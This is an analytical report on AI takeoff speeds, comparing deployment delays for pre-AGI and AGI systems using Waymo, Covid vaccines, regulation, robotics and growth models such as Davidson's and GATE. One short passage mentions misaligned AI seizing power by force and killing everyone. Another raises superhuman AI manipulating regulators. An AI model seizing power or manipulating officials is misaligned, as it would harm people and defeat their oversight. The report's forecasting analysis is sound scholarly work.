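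Even so, the process was much faster than usual. New vaccines had typically taken about ten years, and the quickest before 2020, for mumps, took about four. For Covid, companies overlapped stages they normally run one after another, and governments paid them to start production before the trials had finished. Because demand was so high, Shulman had bet, correctly, that approval and deployment would be faster than ever.

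Yudkowsky thought that Shulman's way of reasoning, applied in early 2020, would have wrongly predicted that some countries would quickly build vaccine factories and sell doses to willing buyers such as Israel before US approval. Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals are in the most regulated tenth of the economy, and that regulators had moved dramatically faster than normal, though still abysmally slowly by any reasonable standard. He also admitted that he had lost an even-odds bet that the United States would control the pandemic.

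In this case, urgency greatly shortened the delay, and faster design could have done very little. AGI might create similar urgency in many industries at once. But a pre-AGI system that could add 20% to a country's output would also justify hurrying, so urgency is not a clear reason to expect the delay to fall only at AGI.

### Driverless taxis

Self-driving cars are a closer test, because Yudkowsky used them in his argument and they are pre-AGI systems. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. It started testing cars with nobody at the wheel in the Phoenix area in 2017 and opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. California's regulator did not let it charge for driverless rides at all hours throughout San Francisco until August 2023.

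By September 2026, when Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, it was operating in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it announced nearly 250 square miles of extra coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, the most in any month so far, according to the state regulator's figures (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

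Regulation explains part of this slow start. Waymo began paid driverless service throughout San Francisco almost three years after it opened service to the public in Phoenix. California can also withdraw permission, as it did in October 2023 after a car from Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian. But Arizona had few rules, and Waymo's service there stayed small for years. In 2021, Shulman thought that Waymo's cars were probably not yet as safe as human drivers and that the company was still trying to lower its costs. If so, some of the apparent deployment delay was due to the cars' lack of ability.

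Yudkowsky's conclusion about timing has held up better than his explanation. Six years after driverless rides first opened to the public, California had about one a day for every 770 residents. If AGI had arrived in 2025, driverless taxis would have contributed almost nothing to world output before then.

A more capable automated driver would probably spread faster. It might need less mapping and testing in each new city, and companies could show regulators its safety record from cities it already served. Waymo's recent expansion suggests this is already happening without AGI. But companies would still have to build new vehicles or convert old ones before even a perfect automated driver could take over most journeys.

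### Workers, liability and the reluctance to hand over decisions

Davidson expects political resistance and caution to delay the deployment of AGI as well as of weaker systems. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them. If AI is aligned, he thinks the economy will take about ten years to go from using it for a fifth of tasks to more than 95%. Besides the usual delays in adopting new technologies, he expects the workers and organisations that AI would replace to try to block it. He also expects people to be slow to let AI make nearly all decisions, even with strong evidence that it is safe.

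A ten-year rollout would probably pass the doubling test. Suppose AI's share of work, $s$, rises steadily from 20% to 95% over the decade, and people move to whatever work remains, so that output is proportional to $1/(1-s)$. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI does 85% of the work. Four years earlier AI did 55%, so output triples over those four years. The formula ignores shortages of machinery and customers, which would slow growth most towards the end, when it would otherwise be fastest.

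More capable AI could strengthen or weaken workers' resistance. An AI that can do a fifth of everyone's tasks threatens few whole jobs, while one that can do all of them threatens most people's income, so far more people would have reason to oppose it. But strikes would become less effective, because employers could replace the strikers with AI. Binder warns that governments might also have less reason to listen to citizens they no longer need as taxpayers or soldiers. Voters could still get laws passed in the meantime, so resistance might delay AGI for some years even if it eventually failed.

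Liability is less of an obstacle when a system makes fewer mistakes. If an AI wrongly refuses one claim in a thousand instead of one in fifty, the insurer faces fewer lawsuits and can buy cover against them more cheaply. But more capable systems are also given larger decisions. A wrong summary wastes ten minutes of a claims handler's time, whereas a wrong decision about which risks to insure could bankrupt the company. Its directors might therefore keep a person in charge of such decisions long after AI had become better at them.

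Requiring a person slows the economy more when law or custom reserves more work for people. Binder calculates that if people still have to do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers, because those who used to do the other tasks can move to the reserved one. This assumes they can learn that task and get any licence it requires, so a rule that only judges may decide cases would limit output much sooner than a rule that an adult must approve a delivery.

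Competition can also make people less cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy, suggested in a conversation with Arvind Narayanan that human chief executives might have to let AI make their decisions because every rival was doing so. Narayanan agreed that the world was heading that way but expected it to take decades. In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano accepted that an abrupt takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing.

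Davidson counters that superhuman AI might get past such barriers quickly and honestly. For example, regulators might keep pre-AGI systems out of medicine until an aligned superintelligence convinced them in good faith that wider use would cure diseases. It could answer every objection and design the studies that officials asked for. This would shorten the delay for superintelligence much more than for earlier systems. But officials would struggle to tell an honest argument from a manipulative one, and a more persuasive AI would give them more reason to be wary. They might sensibly insist on watching it work for a few years.

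None of these limits would restrain a misaligned AI that could ignore human decisions, as in Davidson's case of an AGI that takes power by force. He expects the jump in AI's impact to come when misaligned systems first realise together that they can seize power. Yudkowsky expected roughly normal growth until AI killed everyone. He was willing to count AI's consumption of the solar system as a one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it, but it would hardly count if output means goods and services that people value.

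### Developers that keep their best systems

Davidson also considers that a laboratory may choose to delay selling its AI for reasons other than rules or caution. Chips and researchers are limited, so if the laboratory's best system can do AI research, it may gain more by using that system to build a better one than by serving customers. Each improvement strengthens the case for waiting a little longer. Eventually further improvement becomes difficult, and selling the system becomes its best use. Davidson thinks AI's effect on the economy could then grow extremely fast, as laboratories suddenly try to deploy superhuman systems.

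Suppose a laboratory builds a new generation of AI each year for four years and releases only the last, at the end of the fourth year. The first generation has a release delay of three years and the last has none, so the public gets four years of progress at once. The adoption delay still follows, but firms spend it installing only the best system.

Cotra had a similar worry, that AI companies would aim their systems mainly at speeding up research on AI and chips. They would make enough money to keep going but would not bother to build, say, an excellent personal assistant, because that would be much easier once AI had improved. She thought companies were already putting little more work into their products than they needed to keep investors interested. Narayanan thought this outcome unlikely because he believed much of the learning has to happen through deployment. He agreed that some companies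 had such a strategy, but thought they had been forced to put much more effort into products than they had hoped.

Davidson also gives commercial reasons to expect some earlier deployment. He argues that even a laboratory that puts research first will want easy revenue to attract investors, and that if the leading laboratories hold back, others can specialise in serving the economy. He gave only about a 15% chance that AI would have less than $3 trillion of yearly economic impact before some AI could disempower humanity. This only weakly supports an early doubling, because world output was about $100 trillion a year when he wrote. AI could pass his threshold by adding 3% or 4% to output, while a doubling requires adding 100%.

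### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan's reply to Cotra is part of a broader argument that he and Sayash Kapoor made in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people have to do a lot of work after a method is invented before it affects the economy. They restate the argument in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they say that someone has to build products, organisations have to change how they work, and companies have to deal with regulation.

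In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: new methods, products that use them, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and institutions. Different things limit the speed of each stage. Researchers tend to crowd around the same ideas, products need to be reliable as well as capable, users have to learn what a tool is good for, and organisations, laws and norms have to change. He also thinks that AI has finished learning what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which ties the first stage to the last. His example is self-driving cars. Developers had to put cars on real roads, improve them, and then deploy more, which took decades.

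According to this argument, greater capability does little to shorten the later stages, because they depend on how quickly people and institutions change. Delays would then be unlikely to fall suddenly when AGI arrives.

The weakest part of Narayanan's argument is the assumption that later systems will need as much experience in each field as self-driving cars did. He told Cotra that it would be very convincing evidence against him if developers trained AI mostly in the laboratory to plan a wedding, or to draft an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. A general personal assistant that worked reliably from the start would also be a big shift. Either development would suggest that one of his speed limits depends on AI's current weaknesses, but it wouldn't show that legislatures or courts can move faster.

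### Robots, factories and power

Even if everyone is allowed and willing to use AGI, it still needs equipment to do physical work. Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, use the term "industrial explosion" for the growth that could follow. *The industrial explosion* describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers and raises their productivity, which the post argues could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and automated factories build more robots and factories, so the total stock of equipment doubles about once a year with current technology. Finally, very small machines build things far faster.

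Binder reaches a similar figure by a different method, using 2017 US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that if robots did all the labour and the economy reinvested everything it made, output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Today's economy cannot grow this fast because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. With robots doing the labour, reinvesting only half of output would still double it every 20 months. Growth would hardly slow even if the robots and their chips cost ten times as much.

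Growth would be slower at first. The world has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to build them, so Binder thinks overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. In the short run, investors would bid up machinery prices and construction workers' wages, and factories might even hire more people.

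The number of robots might also double in less than a year. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the return on robots to argue that their effective number could double in months even if their earnings alone funded the expansion, and faster with outside investment, as long as factories did not take too long to build. The paper also cites living things as evidence of what is physically possible. Duckweed, for example, can double its mass in less than two days. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling times as short as a week and the limits on natural resources that could prevent them.

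The difference between a year and a few months determines whether the build-out passes the doubling test. Suppose automated industry starts very small and grows at a steady rate, while the rest of the economy grows 3% a year.

| Time for automated industry to double | Growth in total output over the four years before the first one-year doubling |
|---|---|
| 12 months | Total output never quite doubles in one year |
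| 9 months | 207% |
| 6 months | 67% |
| 3 months | 20% |

The threshold is a doubling time of a little over seven months. If automated industry takes longer than that to double, a four-year doubling of the world economy comes before the first one-year doubling, even if pre-AGI systems contributed nothing. Binder's estimates are slower than the threshold. So is the yearly copying in *The industrial explosion*, but the stage before it could change the result. If AI-directed workers increased total output tenfold in three years, output would more than double in an average year, and the first one-year doubling could begin almost as soon as AGI was in use. Both analyses measure physical production, and growth in that production would raise gross world product by less if the goods became very cheap.

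A shortage of physical capital could therefore produce the slower doubling that fast adoption of AGI seemed to rule out. But this doubling would come after AGI, while robots and power stations were still scarce. Christiano expected unusually fast economic growth before the most powerful systems arrived, which would warn people that they were coming. A doubling that began only after AGI would pass his test without providing that warning.

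## A calculation: how changing delays alter the order of doublings

There are reasons for the deployment delay to fall as AI improves and reasons for it to rise. The effect of either change depends on how quickly the delay changes and how quickly AI improves. The calculations in this section are this report's own, but they use Davidson's estimates and a simple model of the economy from Christiano.

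### When a later system overtakes an earlier one

Let $s$ be the year in which AI becomes able to do some kind of work, and let $L(s)$ be the deployment delay for AI that reaches this level in year $s$. If the work affects output only at the end of the delay, it does so in year

$$t = s + L(s).$$

For an earlier system that becomes capable in year $s_1$ and a later one in year $s_2$, the time between their effects is

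$$t_2 - t_1 = (s_2 - s_1) + L(s_2) - L(s_1).$$

Suppose claims software arrives five years before AGI and takes eight years to spread, while AGI takes one. AGI is then in wide use six years after the claims software arrives, two years before the software itself is. With these delays, AGI overtakes every system that arrived less than seven years before it. The same difference in delays causes the "sonic boom" that Aschenbrenner described.

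An earlier system can also have too little time without being overtaken. To affect output for four years before AGI does, it must become capable at least

$$4 + L(s_1) - L(s_2)$$

years before AGI. If both systems take eight years to spread, a lead of four years is enough. If the earlier one takes eight years and AGI takes one, the lead has to be 11 years.

Yudkowsky described a schedule of this kind in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), which contains comments on Christiano's 2018 post followed by a conversation. He imagined a gradualist who expects an economically powerful AI to appear five years before AGI, win mass adoption in one year and double the world economy in the next four. If AGI takes effect immediately, the earlier AI has exactly the four years it needs, because 5 + 0 − 1 = 4. Yudkowsky found the scenario "weirdly specific" and asked why nobody would manage to build AGI during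 those five years. Slower adoption would also leave too little time for a four-year doubling. If the earlier AI took three years to spread, only two years would remain.

In a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suspects that many people who are not very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the world. In the formula, they give AGI an early $s$ and a large $L$. This can affect the order of doublings only if they expect a different delay for earlier systems.

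### Davidson's three and ten years

Davidson's central guesses in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* were about three years for AI's abilities to go from a fifth of tasks to all of them, and about ten for its actual use to do nearly the same. Rearranging the formula gives a rough estimate of how he expects delays to change:

$$L(s_2) - L(s_1) = 10 - 3 = 7 \text{ years.}$$

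If the first fifth of tasks took four years to deploy, the last tasks would take about 11. This is the opposite of the claim that AGI would spread faster than earlier systems.

The seven years are approximate because one interval ends at 100% of cognitive tasks and the other at a little over 95% of economic tasks. These delays also exclude any integration work before the final year, because of how he defines what AI can "readily" do.

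He held the ten-year guess weakly, and only for aligned AI. His three-year figure is the middle of a wide range, with about a 25% chance of less than one year and a 20% chance of more than ten. If the capabilities took ten years and deployment still took ten, the delay would not change.

Davidson also expects AI research and development to be an exception. Regulation applies less strongly there, and laboratories have good reason to use their own systems, so he expects new capabilities to affect that work fairly quickly. The delay in AI research would then change little, even while it lengthened in the rest of the economy.

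### Christiano's two-part economy

The order of two effects does not determine how much output grows between them. To calculate that growth, we can use a model from Christiano's reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, which adds AI output to human output. For simplicity, let human output stay fixed at 1 and AI output, $A$, multiply by $k$ every year.

Total output is then $1 + A$ now and $1 + kA$ a year later. The first one-year doubling begins when

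$$1 + kA = 2(1 + A), \quad \text{so} \quad A = \frac{1}{k-2}.$$

With the threefold growth that Christiano assumed, $A$ is 1.

The doubling never begins if $k$ is two or less. If AI output doubles while human output stays the same, total output grows by less than a factor of two, however large AI output has become. A commenter under the post suggested twofold growth instead of Christiano's threefold growth because it seemed to match a doubling of the economy in one year.

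Four years before the one-year doubling begins, AI output is $A/k^4$. Over those four years, total output therefore multiplies by

$$G = \frac{1+A}{1+A/k^4} = \frac{k-1}{k-2+k^{-4}}.$$

The economy passes the doubling test if $G$ is at least two.

| Yearly growth in AI output, $k$ | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins (human output = 1) | Growth in total output over the four years before | Doubling test |
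|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25-fold | 4 | 4.32-fold | Passes |
| 2.5-fold | 2 | 2.85-fold | Passes |
| 3-fold | 1 | 1.98-fold | Just fails |
| 4-fold | 0.5 | 1.50-fold | Fails |
| 10-fold | 0.125 | 1.12-fold | Fails |

The limit is about 2.97. If human output grows by 3% a year, the limit rises to about 3.2, so Christiano's figure of three is a good approximation.

Christiano guessed that revenue from the relevant AI systems was growing two- to fourfold a year when he replied, which puts the limit in the middle of his range. Aschenbrenner imagined the economic value of AI models growing tenfold every year or two, or 3.2- to tenfold a year, so his range starts at about the limit and goes far above it. Both were describing AI that was still tiny compared with the world economy, and growth could be faster or slower by the time it matters for the test. Christiano placed almost all of his remaining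 probability of a fast takeoff on cases close to the boundary, where even a small change in the deployment delay could affect the result.

### Adding a changing delay

Let $k$ be the yearly growth in what AI could produce if people put every system to full use immediately. Deployed AI output, which counts towards the economy, lags this potential output by the deployment delay.

With a constant delay, deployed output comes later but still multiplies by $k$ every year. When $k$ is 2.5, total output grows 2.85-fold over the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the economy still passes the test.

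Suppose instead that the delay falls by half a year for each year of progress in capability. AI from year 0 takes six years to spread and reaches the economy in year 6. AI from year 2 takes five and arrives in year 7, and AI from year 4 takes four and arrives in year 8. Each calendar year therefore brings two years of progress into use, so deployed AI output grows by $2.5^2$, or 6.25-fold, a year.

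If the delay rises by half a year for each year of progress, AI from year 0 still arrives in year 6, but AI from year 2 takes seven years to deploy and arrives in year 9. Two years of progress therefore reach the economy over three years, so deployed output grows only about 1.84-fold a year.

In general, let $L'$ be the number of years by which the delay changes for each year of progress. It is negative when the delay falls. One year of progress then takes $1 + L'$ calendar years to reach the economy, so each calendar year multiplies deployed AI output by

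$$k^{1/(1+L')}.$$

The table applies this formula to AI whose potential output grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Change in the delay per year of progress | Yearly growth in deployed AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins (human output = 1) | Growth in total output over the four years before | Doubling test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.5 years | 6.25-fold | 0.24 | 1.24-fold | Fails |
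| Falls by 0.25 years | 3.39-fold | 0.72 | 1.71-fold | Fails |
| Falls by 0.1 years | 2.77-fold | 1.30 | 2.25-fold | Passes |
| Constant | 2.5-fold | 2 | 2.85-fold | Passes |
| Rises by 0.25 years | 2.08-fold | 12.3 | 8.03-fold | Passes |
| Rises by 0.5 years | 1.84-fold | Never begins | Not applicable | No one-year doubling |

With a constant delay, total output grows by 7%, 17%, 36% and 67% in the four years before the first year in which it doubles. When the delay falls by half a year per year, output grows by 0.1%, 0.5%, 3% and 19% over the same four years. With the falling delay, growth would show little out of the ordinary until the last of those years, even though AI's abilities improve at the same steady rate in both cases.

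If potential AI output grows 2.5-fold a year, a modest fall in the delay is enough to make the economy fail the test. The threshold is a fall of about 0.16 years, or two months, per year of progress. At that rate, the delay would shorten by slightly less than a year in total over the four years before the first one-year doubling and the year of the doubling itself. If potential AI output only doubled each year, the delay would have to fall by more than about 0.36 years per year for the economy to fail. If it grew fourfold a year, the economy would fail even with a constant delay, and would pass only if the delay rose by about 0.27 years or more per year.

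In all three cases in the table where the delay falls, it passes through the intermediate values that Christiano predicted in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, but two of the three fail the test. Intermediate delays therefore support his argument only if the delay falls slowly enough.

It also supports part of Yudkowsky's reply, that even if technology improves smoothly, its impact on the world usually does not. Here, AI's abilities grow steadily and the delay falls in a straight line, yet output goes from almost normal growth to doubling within about two years. But Yudkowsky was mainly arguing for jumps in capability, and this calculation includes none.

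Davidson's guesses give a very different result. If the delay lengthens by seven years during three years of progress, $L'$ is 7/3 and deployed AI output grows by a factor of $k^{0.3}$ a year. Potential output would then have to grow more than tenfold a year for total output ever to double in one year, and about 38-fold a year to fail the test. Davidson thinks effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train AI with improvements in algorithms, will probably rise more than fivefold a year over this period and could rise 100-fold. Potential output may grow at a different rate, so his estimates do not settle which of these cases would occur.

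### Falls that run out and falls that come at once

The four years before the first one-year doubling and the doubling itself take five calendar years. If the delay falls by half a year per year of progress, ten years of progress come into use in that time, and the delay falls by five years. Because a delay cannot fall below zero, it must start at five years or more for deployed AI to grow 6.25-fold a year throughout.

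If the starting delay is shorter, the result depends on how large AI output is when the delay stops falling. Suppose the delay reaches zero just as AI output equals human output. Deployed AI then goes back to growing 2.5-fold a year, and the first one-year doubling begins only when AI produces twice as much as people. Total output roughly triples over the preceding four years, so the economy passes the test. It fails only if the delay keeps falling until AI output is about 1.3 times human output.

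People who expect AGI to be deployed unusually quickly often imagine a more sudden fall in the delay. Suppose the delay is eight years for every system short of AGI and one year for AGI. When AGI comes into wide use, the economy gains seven years of progress at once. If AI's potential output has been growing 2.5-fold a year, deployed AI output multiplies by $2.5^7$, or about 610.

A jump of this kind makes the economy fail the test if AI output just before the jump is large enough for the jump to double total output within a year, but too small for AI to have already completed a four-year doubling. The table gives the lower limit on AI output before the jump for different falls in the delay.

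| Sudden fall in the delay | Immediate increase in AI output | Smallest AI output before the jump for which the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5-fold | 24% of human output |
| 2 years | 6.25-fold | 7% |
| 4 years | 39-fold | 1% |
| 7 years | 610-fold | 0.07% |

The upper limit is about 2.6 times human output in every row. With a constant delay, the first four-year doubling finishes when AI output is slightly larger than human output. That doubling has to finish before the first one-year doubling begins. The one-year doubling can begin up to a year before the jump, and AI output grows another 2.5-fold in that year.

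In an economy where people produce $100 trillion a year, 0.07% is about $70 billion. A sudden seven-year fall in the deployment delay would therefore prevent a four-year doubling from coming first across a wide range of AI output, from tens of billions of dollars a year to more than twice what people produce. A one-year fall would do so only if AI already produced about $24 trillion a year. If AI output is below the lower limit, the jump is too small to double the economy, so AI continues to grow 2.5-fold a year and a four-year doubling comes first.

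No technology comes into wide use everywhere at once, so a 610-fold increase in deployed AI output would be spread over time. Even if it took four years, it would combine with the usual 2.5-fold yearly growth to make deployed output grow about 12-fold a year, which is four times the limit for passing the test.

### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that AI is a perfect substitute for people. If AI cannot do some bottleneck tasks, output would grow more slowly than in these tables. Christiano thought that even modest gains from combining people and AI would slow takeoff significantly. A commenter thought the effect would be small enough to ignore.

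The calculation also applies one delay to every industry. If delays fall in some industries and stay constant in others, the first group soon produces most of the AI output. Suppose AI output in each group starts at 1% of all human output and grows 6.25-fold a year in the first group and 2.5-fold in the second. After two years, AI output equals 39% of human output in the first group and only 6% in the second. The first group's AI output could keep growing at that rate only if its products had enough customers, which is an assumption built into the two-part economy.

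Leaving out ordinary growth in human output makes the test slightly harder to pass, but including it would change the result only in cases near the boundary. Holding $k$ constant is a larger simplification. Christiano expected that investment in AI might grow more slowly by the time AI could transform the economy, which would lower $k$. He also thought that AI might start to speed up its own development while its total output was still small, because a large share of AI would work on AI research. That would raise $k$ before most of the economy had changed.

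Christiano's last complication is how to value that research. If an hour of AI research counts for much more than an hour of other work, AI output becomes large earlier than if both counted equally. He thought takeoff would probably be fast by some reasonable measures of output and slow by others.

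## Growth models: where they include delays and where they leave them out

Christiano's two-part economy takes the growth of AI output as given and treats AI as a perfect substitute for people. Growth models instead calculate that growth from investment in chips, research and machinery, and in most of them the tasks AI cannot do limit total output. Several predict very fast growth, but they generally assume that people use AI as soon as it can do a task.

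The effect of adding a missing delay to a growth model depends on whether the delayed work would have helped to produce more AI. If insurers take six years to adopt claims software, and AI research does not depend on insurers, the insurers' gains arrive six years late. If AI laboratories have the same delay in using their own systems for research, AI itself improves more slowly.

### From computing power to automated tasks

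Davidson built his Full Takeoff Model to estimate how quickly AI would go from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. In the model, AI improves as developers train it with more effective compute, which they can increase by spending more on chips, buying chips that do more calculations per dollar, or finding algorithms that need fewer calculations.

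His best guess is that training AGI takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can readily do a fifth of tasks. In the summary Open Philanthropy published, he calls anything from ten to 100 million times plausible, because the evidence is weak and conflicting. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. He guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap between the two levels of AI, which would make it about 100,000-fold. A comparison of human brain sizes with IQ scores suggested a gap of only about 100-fold. The gap could exceed 100,000-fold if the hardest tasks require training on work that lasts months instead of seconds.

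Davidson then calculated how long developers would take to cross the gap.

| Calculation | Years from a fifth of tasks to all of them |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, with nobody using the AI | 8 |
| More detailed model, with nobody using the AI | 12 |
| The same model, with AI doing part of the research and other work | 5 |
| Median of many runs with different assumptions | 3 |

In the first two rows, developers build AI only for demonstrations. Putting it to work cuts 12 years to five, so deployment affects how soon AGI arrives. A long deployment delay for pre-AGI systems would postpone their contribution to output. If it also delayed AI research, AGI would arrive later, and those systems would have more years to contribute before then.

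Slow adoption by insurers would slow research only a little in this model. If economic growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows only about four percentage points faster, and Davidson already expects that spending to double every three years or faster. He also assumes that investment in AI surges once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, whether or not anyone has automated them. In practice, investors might wait for revenue, which depends on adoption. The model does include a delay between hardware research and better chips, because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade or build factories.

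### What automation does to output

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, which are formulas for how much a given mix of labour, equipment and AI produces. One covers goods and services, one hardware research and one software research. Their results in each period determine how much equipment, computing power and automation is available in the next.

If AI does a share $s$ of tasks and only matches what people did before, output rises by the usual factor of $1/(1-s)$ as people move to the remaining tasks. Davidson treats this as the minimum gain. Running many more AIs raises output further, but the tasks that people still do limit the gain. With unlimited AI for the automated tasks, he puts the maximum at

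$$\frac{1}{(1-s)^3}.$$

The exponent of three comes from his guess about how well more of one task can make up for less of another.

| Share of tasks AI does | Output if AI only keeps up | Output with unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 1.95-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

By these formulas, output doubles when AI does between 21% and 50% of tasks, so pre-AGI systems could double the economy if people have time to put them to use.

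These formulas leave out equipment. In the full model, machines and buildings do a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can do. A standard formula of this kind is

$$Y = \left(aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is equipment, $L$ is cognitive labour, $a$ is the weight on equipment, and a negative $\rho$ means that neither input can fully replace the other. Measure all three so that they start at 1. If $\rho$ is −0.5 and cognitive labour becomes unlimited, the second term vanishes and output approaches $1/a^2$. With a weight of one half, output can rise no more than fourfold until there is more equipment or better technology.

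Davidson gives a limit of about fourfold in his *Takeoff speeds report* and about sixfold in the summary, where he calls it a wild guess. In the simple formula, lowering the weight on equipment from 50% to 40% is enough to raise the limit by that much.

A fourfold limit still allows output to double within a year. If AGI came into use everywhere within months, output could double twice with existing factories and power stations. If the same gain took eight years at a steady rate, output would grow by 19% a year and double every four years.

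Davidson's simulated output figures leave out deployment delays. Once AI does slightly more of a task than people did, it becomes profitable for those workers to move to tasks that AI has not yet automated, and in the model they do so immediately. A simulated claims handler, for example, needs no retraining and no time to find another job.

He did use his own judgment to adjust his forecasts of capability for delays in training and deployment and for sudden jumps in ability. His median estimate of the time AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of tasks to all of them stayed at about three years, but the range widened. He gave a 10% chance that it would take less than 0.3 years, compared with 0.8 years in the model, and a 10% chance that it would take more than 20 years, compared with 12.5 in the model. His ten-year estimate for actual deployment is a separate guess.

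In the full report, Davidson also guessed that a couple of doublings of the economy would each take a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and that later doublings would each take slightly more than half as long. Christiano's test uses a fall to a quarter in one step as its boundary, so Davidson's central guess was close to it. He also gave more than a 20% chance that one doubling would take less than an eighth as long as the one before.

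### Investment that takes time

The research group Epoch AI built its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, around a similar feedback loop. Investment pays for computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. In *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, AI research and other equipment to make people as well off as possible over time.

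GATE includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to expand quickly. If ordinary equipment expands by a fraction $x$ of the existing stock in a year, each dollar's worth costs

$$1 + \frac{ax}{2} \text{ dollars,}$$

where $a$ is roughly the number of years over which the stock could double without serious extra cost. If $a$ is two, adding 10% in a year costs $1.10 for each dollar of equipment, and doubling the stock in a year costs $2. The cost of chips rises even more steeply, because a chip factory takes about two years to build. About 30% of the stock of chips also wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

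These costs slow the growth of computing power, which delays both the training of better systems and the running of more copies. They do not slow adoption, because once a system can do a task, the planner can immediately assign computing power to that task without waiting for an insurer to clean its records or a regulator to approve the result. There is also no release delay, because the planner has no competitors and so no commercial reason to hold a system back. *GATE* lists regulation among the bottlenecks that later versions may include.

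The model predicts rapid growth almost immediately. According to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, world output grows by 23% in 2027 in the default run. *On Not Feeling the AGI* puts the additional growth at roughly 30% a year. At a steady 23%, output doubles in a little over three years, and at 33% in about two and a half. If growth stayed in that range, output would double within four years but never within one.

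Growth begins this early partly because the planner invests so much. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of that, so a planner who knows that automation is coming finds enormous spending worthwhile. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* calls the immediate jump in spending to 20% of world output unrealistic and advises against treating the results as precise predictions.

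Critics have questioned both the delays that GATE includes and those it omits. In *GATE review*, the outside reviewer Golub called its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial. *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that by ignoring regulatory, legal and social friction, Epoch left out the questions that matter most if there is no takeoff. But GATE also holds technology outside AI constant, so it leaves out the growth that would come from AI discovering better ways to make steel or run a hospital.

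Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu added a delay directly in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30%. In one of their models, people invest part of output in machines and AI workers, which produce more output to invest. If running an AI as productive as a person costs $15,000, investing a fifth of output is enough for 30% growth. If AI needs ten times as much computing power, such growth becomes unlikely at 2023 chip prices.

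They then suppose that investment takes effect gradually. Let $r$ be the growth rate without a delay, $D$ the average delay in years and $g$ the eventual growth rate, with both rates compounding continuously. Their result is equivalent to

$$g(1+gD) = r.$$

The table applies this to an economy that would double every year if investment took effect immediately.

| Average delay in investment | Eventual growth per year | Time to double |
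|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 year |
| 1 year | 60% | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 48% | 1.8 years |
| 4 years | 36% | 2.2 years |
| 8 years | 27% | 2.9 years |

In this model, a constant delay permanently lowers growth, because deploying machines late also delays the output that pays for the next machines. In Christiano's two-part economy, a constant delay only postponed growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu expected investment delays to reduce growth to about 60% of what it would otherwise be, and thought they could ignore this because they were less certain about other figures. That is reasonable when the question is whether growth can reach 30%. But in the doubling test, even a one-year investment delay can prevent a one-year doubling.

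### Regulation and the pace of automation

Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that regulation would prevent explosive growth at 10% to 33%. As a precedent, they described how England tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually repealed the bans.

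They asked whether explosive growth would occur at any time this century. A rule that delayed AI by ten years would hardly affect the answer, but it could determine whether pre-AGI systems had time to double output before AGI came into use.

Slow automation could also spread the gains over many years. If output rose 10,000-fold at a steady rate, it would grow by about 12% a year over 80 years, or 26% a year over 40 years. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that AI could plausibly take at most about 30 to 40 years to go from its first large economic effects to full automation. They also expected growth to speed up towards the end, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

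The lower of Davidson's two formulas shows how fast automation has to be for the economy to fail the doubling test. Suppose AI takes over all tasks at a steady pace in $N$ years, and people move to the tasks that remain. AI takes over $1/N$ of the tasks each year, so the first one-year doubling begins when $2/N$ of them remain. Output is then $N/2$ times its original level.

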